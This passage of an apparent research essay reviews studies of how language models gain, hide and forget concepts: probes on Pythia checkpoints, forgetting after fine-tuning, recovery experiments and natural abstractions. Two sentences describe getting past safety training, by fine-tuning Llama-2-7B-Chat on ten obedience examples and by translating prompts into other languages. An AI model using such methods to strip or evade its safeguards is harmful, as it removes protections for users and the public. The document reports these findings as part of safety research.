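When He and colleagues gave an early checkpoint of the 1-billion-weight Pythia the words "The keys to the cabinet", it preferred "is" to "are". They then took the same final activation vector and multiplied it by the output matrix from the end of training. Now "are" scored higher. The change in a token's score between two checkpoints has three parts,

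Δ(h·w_v) = Δh·w_v + h·Δw_v + Δh·Δw_v,

so a better answer may come from better activations, a better output matrix, or both changing together.

To separate what the model encoded from what it expressed, they trained probes to read from the final activations whether the subject was singular or plural, using 320 simple sentence openings. At step 512 of the 6.9-billion-weight model, the probe was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the untrained model, while the model's own outputs were at chance, 50%. Probes given only the words of the prompt, or random numbers in place of activations, also stayed near chance. By step 2,000 both the probe and the outputs were right 100% of the time. The model therefore encoded subject number before it expressed it in its outputs.

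An immature output matrix is only part of the explanation. The best output matrix from any other intermediate checkpoint also scored about 49% on the activations from step 512, so the information in them was not yet in a form that any of these matrices could use. The swap in the "keys" example is also ambiguous. Across all 320 openings, the final matrix raised accuracy at step 1,000 from 80% to 92.5%. But after He and colleagues rotated the final matrix to align as closely as possible with the one from step 1,000, accuracy fell to 57%.

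Better evidence for the role of the output matrix comes from small models trained for the study, each with 31 million weights. Three of them differed only in the step size for the output matrix. With a larger step size, the matrix's features peaked earlier and the gap between probe and outputs closed sooner, but the final losses hardly differed.

Some gaps between probe accuracy and model behavior remained at the end of training. In openings like "The author that admires the senators", a probe on the 6.9-billion-parameter model always identified whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model chose the right verb only 75% of the time.

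Another of their tests asked the model which of two numbers is smaller. Its accuracy reached about 75% somewhere between steps 128 and 2,000, then fell to 45% by the end of training, which looks like forgetting. A probe for the right answer scored 100% on the final activations, but this is weak evidence that the model still compares the numbers. The probe also scored 86% on the untrained network, probably because it could learn each number's size from its token. Applying an output matrix from another checkpoint to the final activations gave 66% accuracy, so the final outputs probably understate what the model encodes, though not necessarily by much.

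### Errors that look like loss

A concept that is still in the network can look lost for several reasons, and most of them have a fairly simple test.

When an old probe stops working, the most likely cause is that the feature has rotated. Suppose researchers fit a probe for Mira's belief early in training, and the belief feature later turns by 80 degrees without weakening. The probe now picks up only 17% of the signal (the cosine of 80 degrees), which may be too little to detect among the other features. Researchers can test for this by fitting a new probe to the later checkpoint with the same labelled stories. If the new probe works on held-out stories and the old one doesn't, the feature has moved to a new direction.

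A dictionary may also split one concept into several features. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long passages with repeated patterns. Each appeared and disappeared abruptly, and no two existed during the same stretch of training. Taken separately, they look like three features forming and at least two being lost. To test for splitting, Ge and colleagues searched every checkpoint for vectors pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine above 0.7). After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one such feature active, so the concept had been there throughout. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more features, so refitting with a smaller dictionary is a useful second check. Ge and colleagues describe such splitting as rare, and it may reflect real but slight changes in what the feature responds to.

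A dictionary that is too small causes the opposite mistake, because it has to leave out some concepts or merge them with others. In He and colleagues' dictionaries for the 1-billion-weight Pythia, the share of early-decaying features was 41% with 8,192 features, 34% with 16,384 and 24% with 24,576. Reconstruction quality can also vary between checkpoints. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the rebuilt ones, the model's loss rose by 0.03 at the first checkpoint, 0.16 at the second and 0.54 at the last. Some of that increase occurs because a well-trained model has more performance to lose, but the dictionary may still miss most at the last checkpoint, where people would look for a lost concept. Researchers can refit with more features and a different λ. They can also train a probe on h − ĥ, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to rebuild. If the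 probe can detect the concept there, the network still represents it even though the dictionary missed it.

When a concept seems to be missing from a model's outputs, the right comparison is the one He and colleagues made. They compared a probe's predictions, the model's own outputs, and the outputs obtained with other checkpoints' output matrices, all from the same activations. The probe also needs a baseline from the untrained network, as the number task shows.

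A saved checkpoint may be faulty. In the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, the loss on one fixed set of activations was 5.55 with the output matrix from step 116,000, but 2.50 with the matrix from step 102,000 and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. Someone who tested only the checkpoint from step 116,000 might report a dramatic case of forgetting, but testing the neighbouring checkpoints exposes the error.

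### The concepts these studies cover

Nearly all the features in these three studies concern tokens, word classes, grammar or repeated text, and none of the studies tracks a feature for belief or intent. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find when categories of meaning emerge. It reports clear thresholds in training time and model size, but we can infer little from a category's emergence about whether it later fades.

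A test of word meanings by He and colleagues comes closest to examining mental concepts. They used WordNet, a dictionary database that sorts words into broad classes such as animals or food, and trained probes to recognise 35 of these classes from the rows of the output matrix in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The probes could recognise all 35 by step 1,000, and their median accuracy was highest at the final checkpoint, at 87%. The 35 classes included verbs of thinking and judging, but not verbs of emotion or nouns for motives, which had too few single-token words to test.

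A model can group "believe" with "think" without keeping track of what Mira believes. The rows of the output matrix are the same for every story, whereas a belief variable has to change when Mira sees someone move the keys. A crosscoder trained on activations could in principle find such a variable, if the model gives it its own direction and the text contains enough stories that involve it. Researchers would then have to test the variable's causal effect on answers to questions about false beliefs, as Bayazit and colleagues did for agreement. They would also have to follow it well beyond the first few thousand training steps, where most of the changes in these studies occur.

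## How much large models forget after pretraining

Pretraining data is shuffled, so common material keeps recurring and the model forgets mostly rare facts. After pretraining, developers deliberately change the data, which recreates the conditions of the 1989 adding experiment in models with billions of weights. Some first continue pretraining on specialised data, such as computer code. Most then use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers. Many add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

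### Counting forgotten questions

A model's average test score can hide forgetting, just as its average loss can. If the model forgets one American president and learns another, its average score can stay the same. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore gave models the same multiple-choice questions before and after post-training and compared the answers one by one. Forgetting, *F*, is the share of questions whose answers went from right to wrong, and backward transfer is the share whose answers went from wrong to right.

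Guessing produces changes of both kinds. Suppose that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among *k* options, and that its accuracy is *a* before training and *a′* after. For every lucky guess there are k − 1 unlucky ones, so lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all the questions. The team subtracts the changes it expects from luck:

F_true = F − (1 − a)(1 − a′)/(k − 1),

and counts a negative result as zero. The correction for backward transfer is the same.

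Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% because 15% of the answers went from right to wrong and 5% went from wrong to right. Subtracting 2% (0.2 × 0.3/3) from each to correct for guessing leaves 13% forgotten and 3% gained. The average score shows only the 10-point drop.

This correction is probably too small. It assumes that, after training, the model is no more likely to miss a question it had guessed correctly than an average question. But a model that didn't know the answer before training often still doesn't know it, and a new guess is then wrong three times out of four. If a model with 80% accuracy took the test twice with no training in between, and guessed afresh each time, 5% of its answers would go from right to wrong by luck, but the formula would subtract only 1.3%.

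Real models don't guess afresh every time, so the leftover noise is smaller than this. Intellect-2, a model with 32 billion weights, gives a rough estimate of that noise because its extra training seems to have changed it very little. It showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer, so differences of a point or so between models mean little.

### Losses at each stage

Harmon and colleagues tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks, which they divided into nearly 100 subjects. The table gives some of their totals as percentages of all questions. The last column divides the loss by the share of questions that the model answered correctly before the training, after removing lucky guesses in the same way.

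| Training | Starting model | Forgotten | Gained | Share of known answers forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 3B | 6.8 | 5.1 | 13% |
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.4 | 5.1 | 9% |
| Continued pretraining on maths | Qwen2.5 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 | 21% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 3B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 17% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 | 9% |
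| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 | 20% |
| Reasoning training (QwQ) | Qwen2.5 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 | 7% |
| Large set of code reasoning (Nemotron) | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 17.7 | 6.7 | 28% |
| Large set of maths (OpenMath2) | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 | 53% |

In the version published in 2026, Harmon and colleagues call forgetting of 10% to 20% moderate and anything below that low. By this standard, most widely used training recipes cause little forgetting, and much less than earlier laboratory experiments had suggested. Heavy losses come from large amounts of training on one narrow subject. OpenThinker2, which was trained on a broader mixture, forgot only 2.9%, though it is also larger, with 32 billion weights.

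The losses vary by subject. Instruction tuning caused the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 to lose 15.2% of its answers on "culture" and gain 3.0%, while on maths it lost 4.5% and gained 15.9%. The "culture" category consists of two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so it is weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general.

Some of the forgotten answers were probably still in the model. When the team read the outputs, they found that some code models had embedded their answers in a program, and some models had replied with a number when the test asked for a letter. In a supplementary test, models that had continued pretraining on code seemed to forget a great deal when given chat-style prompts, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples to show the format.

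The team tried to repair the forgetting by averaging the weights of models from before and after training, hoping to combine the abilities of both, but this simple method did not work reliably. One merged model, made with the reasoning model OpenThinker3, repeated words and phrases and usually failed to reach an answer. The old and new weights were apparently too far apart for their average to be useful. However, the team merged only two models at a time, while other researchers often merge eight or more.

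### The dispute over size

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that larger models forgot more. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, on five writing tasks in turn: simplifying text, writing empathetic dialogue, asking questions, explaining how sentences relate, and composing headlines. After each task they tested general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and they measured forgetting as the average percentage fall from the starting score. Between the models with 1.1 billion and 7.1 billion weights, forgetting rose from 18% to 27% on reading comprehension and from 10% to 18% on general knowledge.

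Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer had reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. According to Harmon and colleagues' summary, they studied pretrained networks of up to about 100 million weights, mostly image classifiers, and found that scale made them more robust to forgetting. Their language experiments showed similar trends. The two studies cover different model sizes and tasks, so both could be right, but much of the disagreement seems to come from how Luo and colleagues calculated their percentages.

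The knowledge test has four options, so guessing earns 25%. The smallest BLOOMZ started at 27.2% and ended at 23.8%. The largest started at 33.1% and ended at 25.6%. Both finished at about chance, and the larger model fell further because it had more to lose, an explanation that Luo and colleagues themselves suggest. A fairer comparison takes only the part of each starting score that exceeds chance and asks how much of it was gone after the last task. Their published scores give these figures:

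| Size of BLOOMZ | Reading: share of above-chance score lost | Reasoning: share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 81% | 50% |
| 1.7 billion | 71% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 73% | 47% |
| 7.1 billion | 66% | 44% |

Chance is 25% for reading and about 37% for reasoning, where questions have two, four or five options. With chance taken into account, the largest model loses the smallest share on reading, and reasoning shows no clear trend. Forgetting was severe at every size, which is the only part of the original finding that still holds.

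The same difficulty affects another of their conclusions, that general instruction tuning protects a model during later training. Alpaca, which is LLaMA tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, kept much more of its reading ability than LLaMA. Its score fell from 44.5% to 37.6%, while LLaMA's fell from 41.4% to 27.6%. But BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, fell further than BLOOM, though it started 10 points higher and still finished slightly ahead.

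Harmon and colleagues found a clearer advantage for larger models. After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights had forgotten 17% of the answers it knew before, compared with 14% for the 7 billion version, 11% for 14 billion and 9% for 32 billion.

Models in such a family also differ in how much training text they get per weight. Developers tend to train every size on a similar amount of text, so the small models get far more tokens per weight. BLOOM's smaller versions were trained on about 341 billion tokens each, which comes to 310 per weight at 1.1 billion weights and 48 at 7.1 billion. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, the models nearest their capacity forgot most. If the same holds for BLOOMZ, the small model should have forgotten more than the large one, which contradicts Luo and colleagues' headline result but fits the recalculated reading scores. The Qwen2.5 trend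 also can't separate the effect of having more weights from the effect of being nearer capacity.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining while keeping model size fixed. After instruction tuning, an OLMo model with a billion weights did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to weights becoming more sensitive to any change as pretraining continues. The result comes from a small model and concerns performance after fine-tuning, which is broader than forgetting. It still matters for very large-scale training, because any robustness gained from a larger model could disappear if the amount of training text grows faster than the model does.

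### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Harmon and colleagues did not separate supervised training from reinforcement learning when they studied reasoning models, because the two led to similar patterns of forgetting. But their models differed in data, size and starting point, which could easily have hidden a difference between the methods.

Direct comparisons tend to find that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science tasks with each method and measured how far particular circuits degraded. Supervised fine-tuning learned the new task faster but disrupted the circuits more. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities but could fail to learn the new task fully.

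A model that has learned little will usually have forgotten little, so methods can only be compared fairly when their models do equally well on the new task. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), Kalajdzievski found that the better a model fitted its new data, the more it forgot. Forgetting also grew as a power law in the number of training steps.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that, at similar performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. The amount of forgetting tracked how far training had shifted the model's outputs on the new task, measured by the KL divergence from the original model.

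An invented example shows why the methods might differ here. The original model answers a question with A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. A is wrong, while B and C are both right. The supervised examples happen to use C every time, so a model that learns them perfectly gives C a probability of 1. Its divergence from the original, averaged over its new answers, is ln(1/0.1), or 2.3. Reinforcement learning rewards B and C equally, but the model already gives B three times as often, so B is reinforced more. The distribution closest to the original that is always right gives B 0.75 and C 0.25, with a divergence of 0.92. Both models now score 100%, but the supervised one has moved much further from the original.

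So the distance from the model's original outputs may matter more than whether the training is supervised or uses reinforcement learning. If the supervised examples had been correct answers sampled from the model itself, that distance would have been about the same as for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee small losses, either. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math with 7 billion weights, which was trained using reinforcement learning, forgot 21.4% of answers in Harmon and colleagues' tests, mostly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages. It was also limited to 4,096 tokens per answer, while most other models had about 32,000. Intellect-2 was also trained using reinforcement learning and forgot almost nothing, but it had barely improved on the maths it was trained for. Harmon and colleagues also cite work by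 Li and others on "temporal forgetting", in which a model can no longer solve problems that it solved at an earlier checkpoint. Li's team saw this with both kinds of training.

### Erased or out of reach

When a model gives a wrong answer after further training, it may have lost the knowledge, or the prompt may just no longer bring it out. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to distinguish these cases. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. They trained a new model first on statements about 100,000 of these people, then on questions about the same people, and then on questions about 20,000 others.

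Within 150 steps of that last stage, accuracy on the first set of questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. It later rose to 20%. The researchers then took checkpoints from throughout training, retrained each one for a single pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Because one invented person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, a model could answer the test questions only if it still had the facts. After retraining, checkpoints from 150 steps into the last stage got nearly everything right, and those from the end of the stage still got 96%. The recovery test was also stricter, because it required the whole answer to match, while the original drop was measured on only the first token.

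Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost what they call task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of question. Their measurements of the weights fit this conclusion. The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the earlier question training had, and seem to have undone that training. Later steps moved the weights in quite different directions, especially in the lowest layers.

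Freezing those lowest layers raised accuracy after training on a sequence of tasks from 11% to 44%. Other methods that kept no old data reached at most 22%. But brief retraining could restore accuracy to well above 44%, so a developer who relies on freezing alone will still see a large drop.

They report a similar reversal in safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat at first refused every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples that recast it as a completely obedient assistant, it refused none. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original training had survived than the birthday result, because ten refusals might teach a model to refuse from scratch, while training on other people's birthdays can't teach it a birthday it has lost.

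Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed a more specific explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). A prompt often leaves its task unstated, so the model has to infer what kind of text should follow. In symbols,

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(task | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, task),

where the sum runs over the possible tasks. Fine-tuning can change the first factor, the model's reading of the task, while the second stays as it was.

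In the story of Mira's keys, the original model might assign probability 0.9 to the task being to say where Mira will look and 0.1 to it being to say where the keys are. If it writes "drawer" with probability 0.95 in the first task and 0.05 in the second, the overall probability of "drawer" is 0.86. If developers then fine-tune it on thousands of factual questions about where objects are, and the two task probabilities swap, the probability of "drawer" drops to 0.14, although the model is as good as ever at working out what Mira believes.

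If this is what happens, a prompt that looks unlike the fine-tuning data should bring the old ability back. Kotha and colleagues tested this by translating prompts into other languages, since most fine-tuning data is in English. The models recovered some of the in-context learning they had lost in instruction tuning. They also produced harmful content that safety training had suppressed.

These results don't rule out that training erases some knowledge. In the biography experiment, a few per cent of the answers did not come back, even though the new task was very like the old one. The heavily trained maths and code models may have lost far more, but nobody has run the same recovery test on them.

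### A weak report of internal damage

*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) claims that fine-tuning does serious damage inside the network. The first version, from January, reported severe disruption in 15–23% of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It also reported that the similarity between middle-layer activity before and after training fell by 0.32 to 0.47. A revised version covers twenty newer models, reportedly trained on programming, maths and medical questions in turn. For the ten open models, it reports that programming accuracy fell by 34 to 47 points and that middle-layer similarities were between 0.41 and 0.61.

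Even if these figures were sound, they would be weak evidence of erasure. The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, is based on how similar the network's activations are for each pair of texts in a set. It compares this pattern before and after training, and a score of 1 means the two patterns match. Rotating all the activations together does not change the score. But if training adds one strong new direction, such as a signal that a text is medical, the score can fall a long way even if every older feature remains.

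There are also good reasons to doubt the figures. The January version listed closed models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, among those whose internals it had analysed, but outsiders can't see the internals of closed models. In the revision, Lundstrom-Imanov concedes that the weights of closed models are inaccessible, yet still reports fine-tuning ten such models without explaining how. One of the open models has 1.6 trillion weights, and retraining it would be very difficult for a single author with no specific grant.

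The numbers look odd. Llama 4 Scout's programming score is 35.1% after all three tasks in one table and also 35.1% after only two in another. The correlation between lost accuracy and middle-layer similarity works out at −0.99 across the ten open models, which differ widely in size and design, and real measurements seldom correlate so closely. One entry in the reference list also gives the full name of ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, as "Micro-Conference on Machine Learning". Unless somebody else reproduces the results, they deserve almost no weight compared with the recovery experiments.

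The circuit measurements in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* are more plausible evidence that fine-tuning changes how a network computes its answers. But they cover only one small model, and a degraded circuit could still recover with a little retraining, as the biography answers did.

### Concepts behind the scores

Every experiment here changes the training data or the training objective, so none of them tests displacement, which can happen without either change. They are still relevant to what might happen to a concept when developers adapt a finished model.

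Two of the tests Harmon and colleagues used come fairly close to the concepts in question. Social IQa asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. Object placements uses stories in which people move things around, and asks where someone would look for one of those things, a longer version of Mira's problem. The published tables report results only for whole groups of tests. After instruction tuning, the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 lost 4.6% of its answers and gained 9.0% in the group that contains object placements, and lost 8.6% and gained 8.3% in the group that contains Social IQa. A sharp fall on either test could be hidden in these totals, but nothing in them suggests that ordinary post-training destroys a model's ability to reason about people.

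Davari and others, cited by Luo and colleagues, found that a network's representations can drift significantly while it still performs well on old tasks. Davari's team suggested fitting a new linear probe to the changed representations to see what they still contain.

The recovery test would need some adjustment for concepts. Suppose a model stops answering "drawer" after fine-tuning, and researchers retrain it on a hundred false-belief stories and test it on a hundred others. If it succeeds, it may have regained access to its old belief variable. It may also have built a new one, because the stories, unlike a list of birthdays, share a general rule that the model can learn and apply to new cases. To tell which happened, the researchers could train an early checkpoint that never had the variable on the same hundred stories. If the fine-tuned model recovers after ten stories and the early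 checkpoint still fails after a hundred, the fine-tuned model probably retained the concept. If both learn at a similar pace, that would suggest the fine-tuned model had to learn it again.

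## Would an accurate predictor still use belief and intent?

A more accurate predictor of people would displace the concept of belief only if it could work without that concept, and nobody has shown whether this is possible in a very large model. This depends partly on how much a more detailed description of a person improves prediction, and on how much computation the extra detail requires.

### The case for loss

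Let *Y* be what Mira does next, *X* a very detailed description of her state, and *Z* a summary that follows from *X*, such as where she thinks her keys are. The lowest average loss that any predictor can reach from the summary alone is H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about *Y* that remains for someone who knows *Z*. From the details it is H(Y|X). The difference is

H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = I(X; Y | Z),

which measures what the details reveal about her behaviour beyond what the summary does. It is above zero whenever the details predict better. Suppose Mira thinks the keys are in the drawer and goes there nine times in ten, but tries her coat first whenever she is in a hurry, which accounts for the tenth. Her belief alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Her belief and her hurry together leave none, so a network that has learned the belief variable can still lower its loss by learning about the hurry.

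The summary *Z* also becomes useless to a predictor that has all the details *X*. Since *Z* is determined by *X*, it adds no information about *Y* once *X* is known, so I(Z; Y | X) = 0. In the thread under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, dxu concluded that models able to represent better abstractions than ours will tend to use them, because the training task rewards accuracy.

### What the details cost

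A real network has limited means. If *R* is whatever it represents about Mira, a fairer measure of how good *R* is would be

H(Y|R) + λC(R),

where C(R) is the cost of computing and storing *R*, and λ is the price of each unit of cost, in bits of loss. Lower is better, so the summary beats the details as long as

λ[C(X) − C(Z)] > I(X; Y | Z).

The network's limits create this tradeoff without gradient descent having to calculate it. Capacity that stores Mira's habits is not available for French grammar, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers to process each token.

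Now imagine a woman who takes a minute to cross a hall with eight doors, each equally likely to be her way out. Someone who knows nothing about her has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about which door she will use. Suppose that 98% of people leave by the door they had in mind and the other 2% switch to one of the other seven at random. For a predictor that knows her intention, the remaining uncertainty is

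0.98 log₂(1/0.98) + 0.02 log₂(7/0.02) ≈ 0.20 bits.

To follow her progress, this predictor only has to move a point towards the intended door, say once a second. Simulating her body and brain step by step would take 6 million updates a minute, even with only 1,000 variables each updated 100 times a second. A realistic simulation would need far more variables.

Another refinement may take less computation. Suppose people change their minds only when their phone rings, phones ring on 4% of crossings, and half the people whose phones ring turn to another door. A predictor that tracks both the goal and the phone has about 0.10 bits of uncertainty left.

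| What the predictor tracks | Updates per crossing | Uncertainty about the door |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3.00 bits |
| The intended door | 60 | 0.20 bits |
| The intended door and the phone | 120 | 0.10 bits |
| The whole body and brain | 6,000,000 | 0 at best |

Moving from the third row to the last is worthwhile only if one bit of accuracy is worth more than about 60 million updates. The predictor in the third row also still uses the woman's goal. It can't use a ringing phone to predict anything about the door unless it knows which door she was heading for, so this refinement, which takes few updates, adds to the human concept instead of replacing it.

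Another predictor might ignore her goal and assume she will keep walking in the direction of her last few steps. When she is halfway across the hall, this would probably work about as well. But if she has to walk around a fountain, she changes direction without changing her intention, and the second predictor needs an extra rule for fountains. A single 3-bit variable for her goal covers every kind of detour, including kinds that never came up in training.

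This example favors human concepts because everyone in it is heading somewhere. The concept of an intended door doesn't help predict the movements of someone pacing during a phone call. The comparison with a full simulation also makes the gap look larger than it need be. Some of the concepts that dxu placed between everyday psychology and physics could require little more computation than a goal and be more accurate. As models grow, λ falls, and such concepts would become practical long before a full simulation does.

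### Dennett's Martians

In "True Believers" (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can effortlessly predict people's behavior from the motions of particles alone. They see clouds of particles rather than brokers, bids and orders to sell, but can still work out closing stock prices days ahead.

Dennett argues that these Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose a broker decides to order 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians predict each movement of his fingers as he dials and each vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have dialled with another finger or used other words, and another broker could have placed the order, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see what these cases have in common, they have missed a real pattern, which people describe by saying that somebody wants to buy the shares.

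In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett says that data contains a pattern if some description of it is shorter than a list of every element, even if the short description makes some mistakes. Talk of beliefs and wants easily meets this test, since it lets people make useful predictions about one another with almost no effort. Dennett also accepts that two observers could describe the same person by different patterns, each with its own errors, and that no further fact would settle which is right. So on his view, the pattern people find in human behaviour can be real even if another mind finds a different one.

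One objection is that the Martians can work out everything Dennett says they would miss, by rerunning the physics with a different finger or broker and noting that the market does the same thing. But they have no reason to group these cases, because doing so would not improve any prediction. Wentworth made much the same point in the 2024 thread when another reader suggested that such a capable system would surely find a way to use human concepts. "But why would it?", he replied, since any objective comes down to some physical outcome, which the simulator predicts better. Dennett thought the Martians could hardly avoid describing themselves and one another in terms of belief. That may be true of creatures that argue and plan together, but it doesn't follow that they would use the concept to predict us.

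The objection seems right to me only in the extreme case Dennett describes, where computation is unlimited. A short description that predicts well is useful to any system with limited computation.

### When the details stop mattering

The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that even a predictor able to model the details might not need them. As Chan, Lang and Jenner explain in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), distant parts of the world mostly don't influence one another in ways that anyone could feasibly predict. A mouse running from a cat needs to track the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair, because noise soon drowns out such small effects. In the notation used above, I(X; Y | Z) is then close to zero for any *Y* far enough away, provided that *Z* is the right summary, and training gives no reward for tracking more detail than *Z* contains. The state of every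 neuron in Mira's head at noon may help to predict her next blink but do little to predict where she looks for her keys at six, by which time her belief about where they are will probably be unchanged.

Chan, Lang and Jenner separate the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from a mathematical claim about what those abstractions are, namely functions of information that the world repeats or conserves. The second claim now has a theorem behind it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains them with a latent, a hidden variable that belongs to the model and not to the data. The theorem has these conditions:

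- Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two observations and assign them the same probabilities.
- Each agent's latent accounts for the whole connection between the observations. For someone who knows the latent, X₁ carries no further news about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation.
- Either observation on its own is enough to work out Alice's latent. They call this redundancy.

A latent that meets both the mediation and redundancy conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed box. We can measure the same temperature in any part of the box, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about the molecules in one part by examining those in a distant part.

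Under these conditions, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. Given Bob's latent, the two observations are independent, yet each determines Alice's latent. Two independent observations can always give the same value for her latent only if just one value is possible, so Bob's latent must determine hers. The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of his only if each observation determines it.

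Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, and a commentary on their paper, *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, proves it again in the language of information theory. In that language the approximate version takes one line. If *N* is Alice's latent and *M* is Bob's, then

H(N|M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(N|X₁) + H(N|X₂).

The left side is the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's. The first term on the right is zero if Bob's latent mediates perfectly, and the other two are zero if Alice's is perfectly redundant. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a biased coin flipped in two batches of 1,000. The two batches almost always have the same majority result, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. Someone who knows the coin's bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result.

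### How far the theorem covers belief

We can apply the bound to Mira. Let *N* be whether she thinks the keys are in the drawer or the pocket, with equal probability. X₁ is what she tells a friend on the phone, and X₂ is where she looks when she gets home. Suppose each matches her belief 98% of the time and the errors are independent. Each observation then leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty about her belief. If Bob's latent mediates perfectly, it leaves at most 0.28 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, so it must contain most of the information in *N*.

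If her words and actions match her belief only 90% of the time, the limit rises to 0.94 bits, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Grouping observations helps, as Wentworth and Lorell note when discussing dice. With three independent signs of her belief on each side, each 90% reliable, the limit falls to about 0.28 bits. The guarantee is therefore much stronger when a belief shows in many ways.

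Hurry is harder to deal with because it could affect both what she says on the phone and where she looks. Her belief would then not explain the whole connection between them, so it would not be a natural latent for those two observations. Natural latents do not always exist. Apart from the coin, Wentworth and Lorell's worked examples are a gas, a die and a random process with a part that changes slowly, all simpler than a person.

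The theorem covers only observations to which Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities. This also limits its use here, because the worry in the 2024 thread is about an AI that predicts people much better than we do. The theorem may still apply to coarse facts, such as which room Mira walks into, if people already predict those as well as the AI does.

Even a perfect guarantee would not show that the AI uses the concept. Suppose that Bob is the quantum-field model and his latent is the physical state of Mira's brain. The theorem then implies that her belief is a function of that state, which is hardly in doubt. It doesn't limit how long or complicated the function is, and Bob may never compute it. Wentworth and Lorell do give an informal reason to expect some systems to represent the concept. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, so a system that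 has to pass information through a narrow channel will often represent it. This argument again depends on the system having limited resources.

The approximate theory also has a gap. A looser kind of natural latent, called stochastic, gives weaker guarantees. The authors thought they had proved that the stricter kind exists wherever a stochastic one does, but an update to the forum version of *Natural Latents* reports that the proof had "a fatal flaw" and that the problem is still open. This matters for belief because a person's behaviour seldom determines exactly what they think.

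### Must other minds share the abstraction?

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the broader hypothesis with a small game. A program moves over a board of 36 squares and scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white one in the bottom half. If the program has to be short, it will probably use the idea of a top half. If memory is unlimited, it can list the right action for each of the 36 squares without ever forming that idea. If the scoring instead rewards white squares round the edge and black ones in the middle, a short program will use "edge" and "middle". The essay concludes that minds share abstractions mostly because they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, not because the world is already divided into those categories.

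A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that similar surroundings are necessary but similar senses are not, at least for very capable systems. People can't see radio waves or infrared light, but found both concepts useful as their science advanced. The defender agreed that it would count against the hypothesis if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals and limits did not converge on similar abstractions. But the defender claimed only that natural abstractions take far fewer resources to use, not that a mind couldn't model the world without them. So the essay's program with unlimited memory, like the quantum-field model, is not a counterexample to the hypothesis as its defenders hold it.

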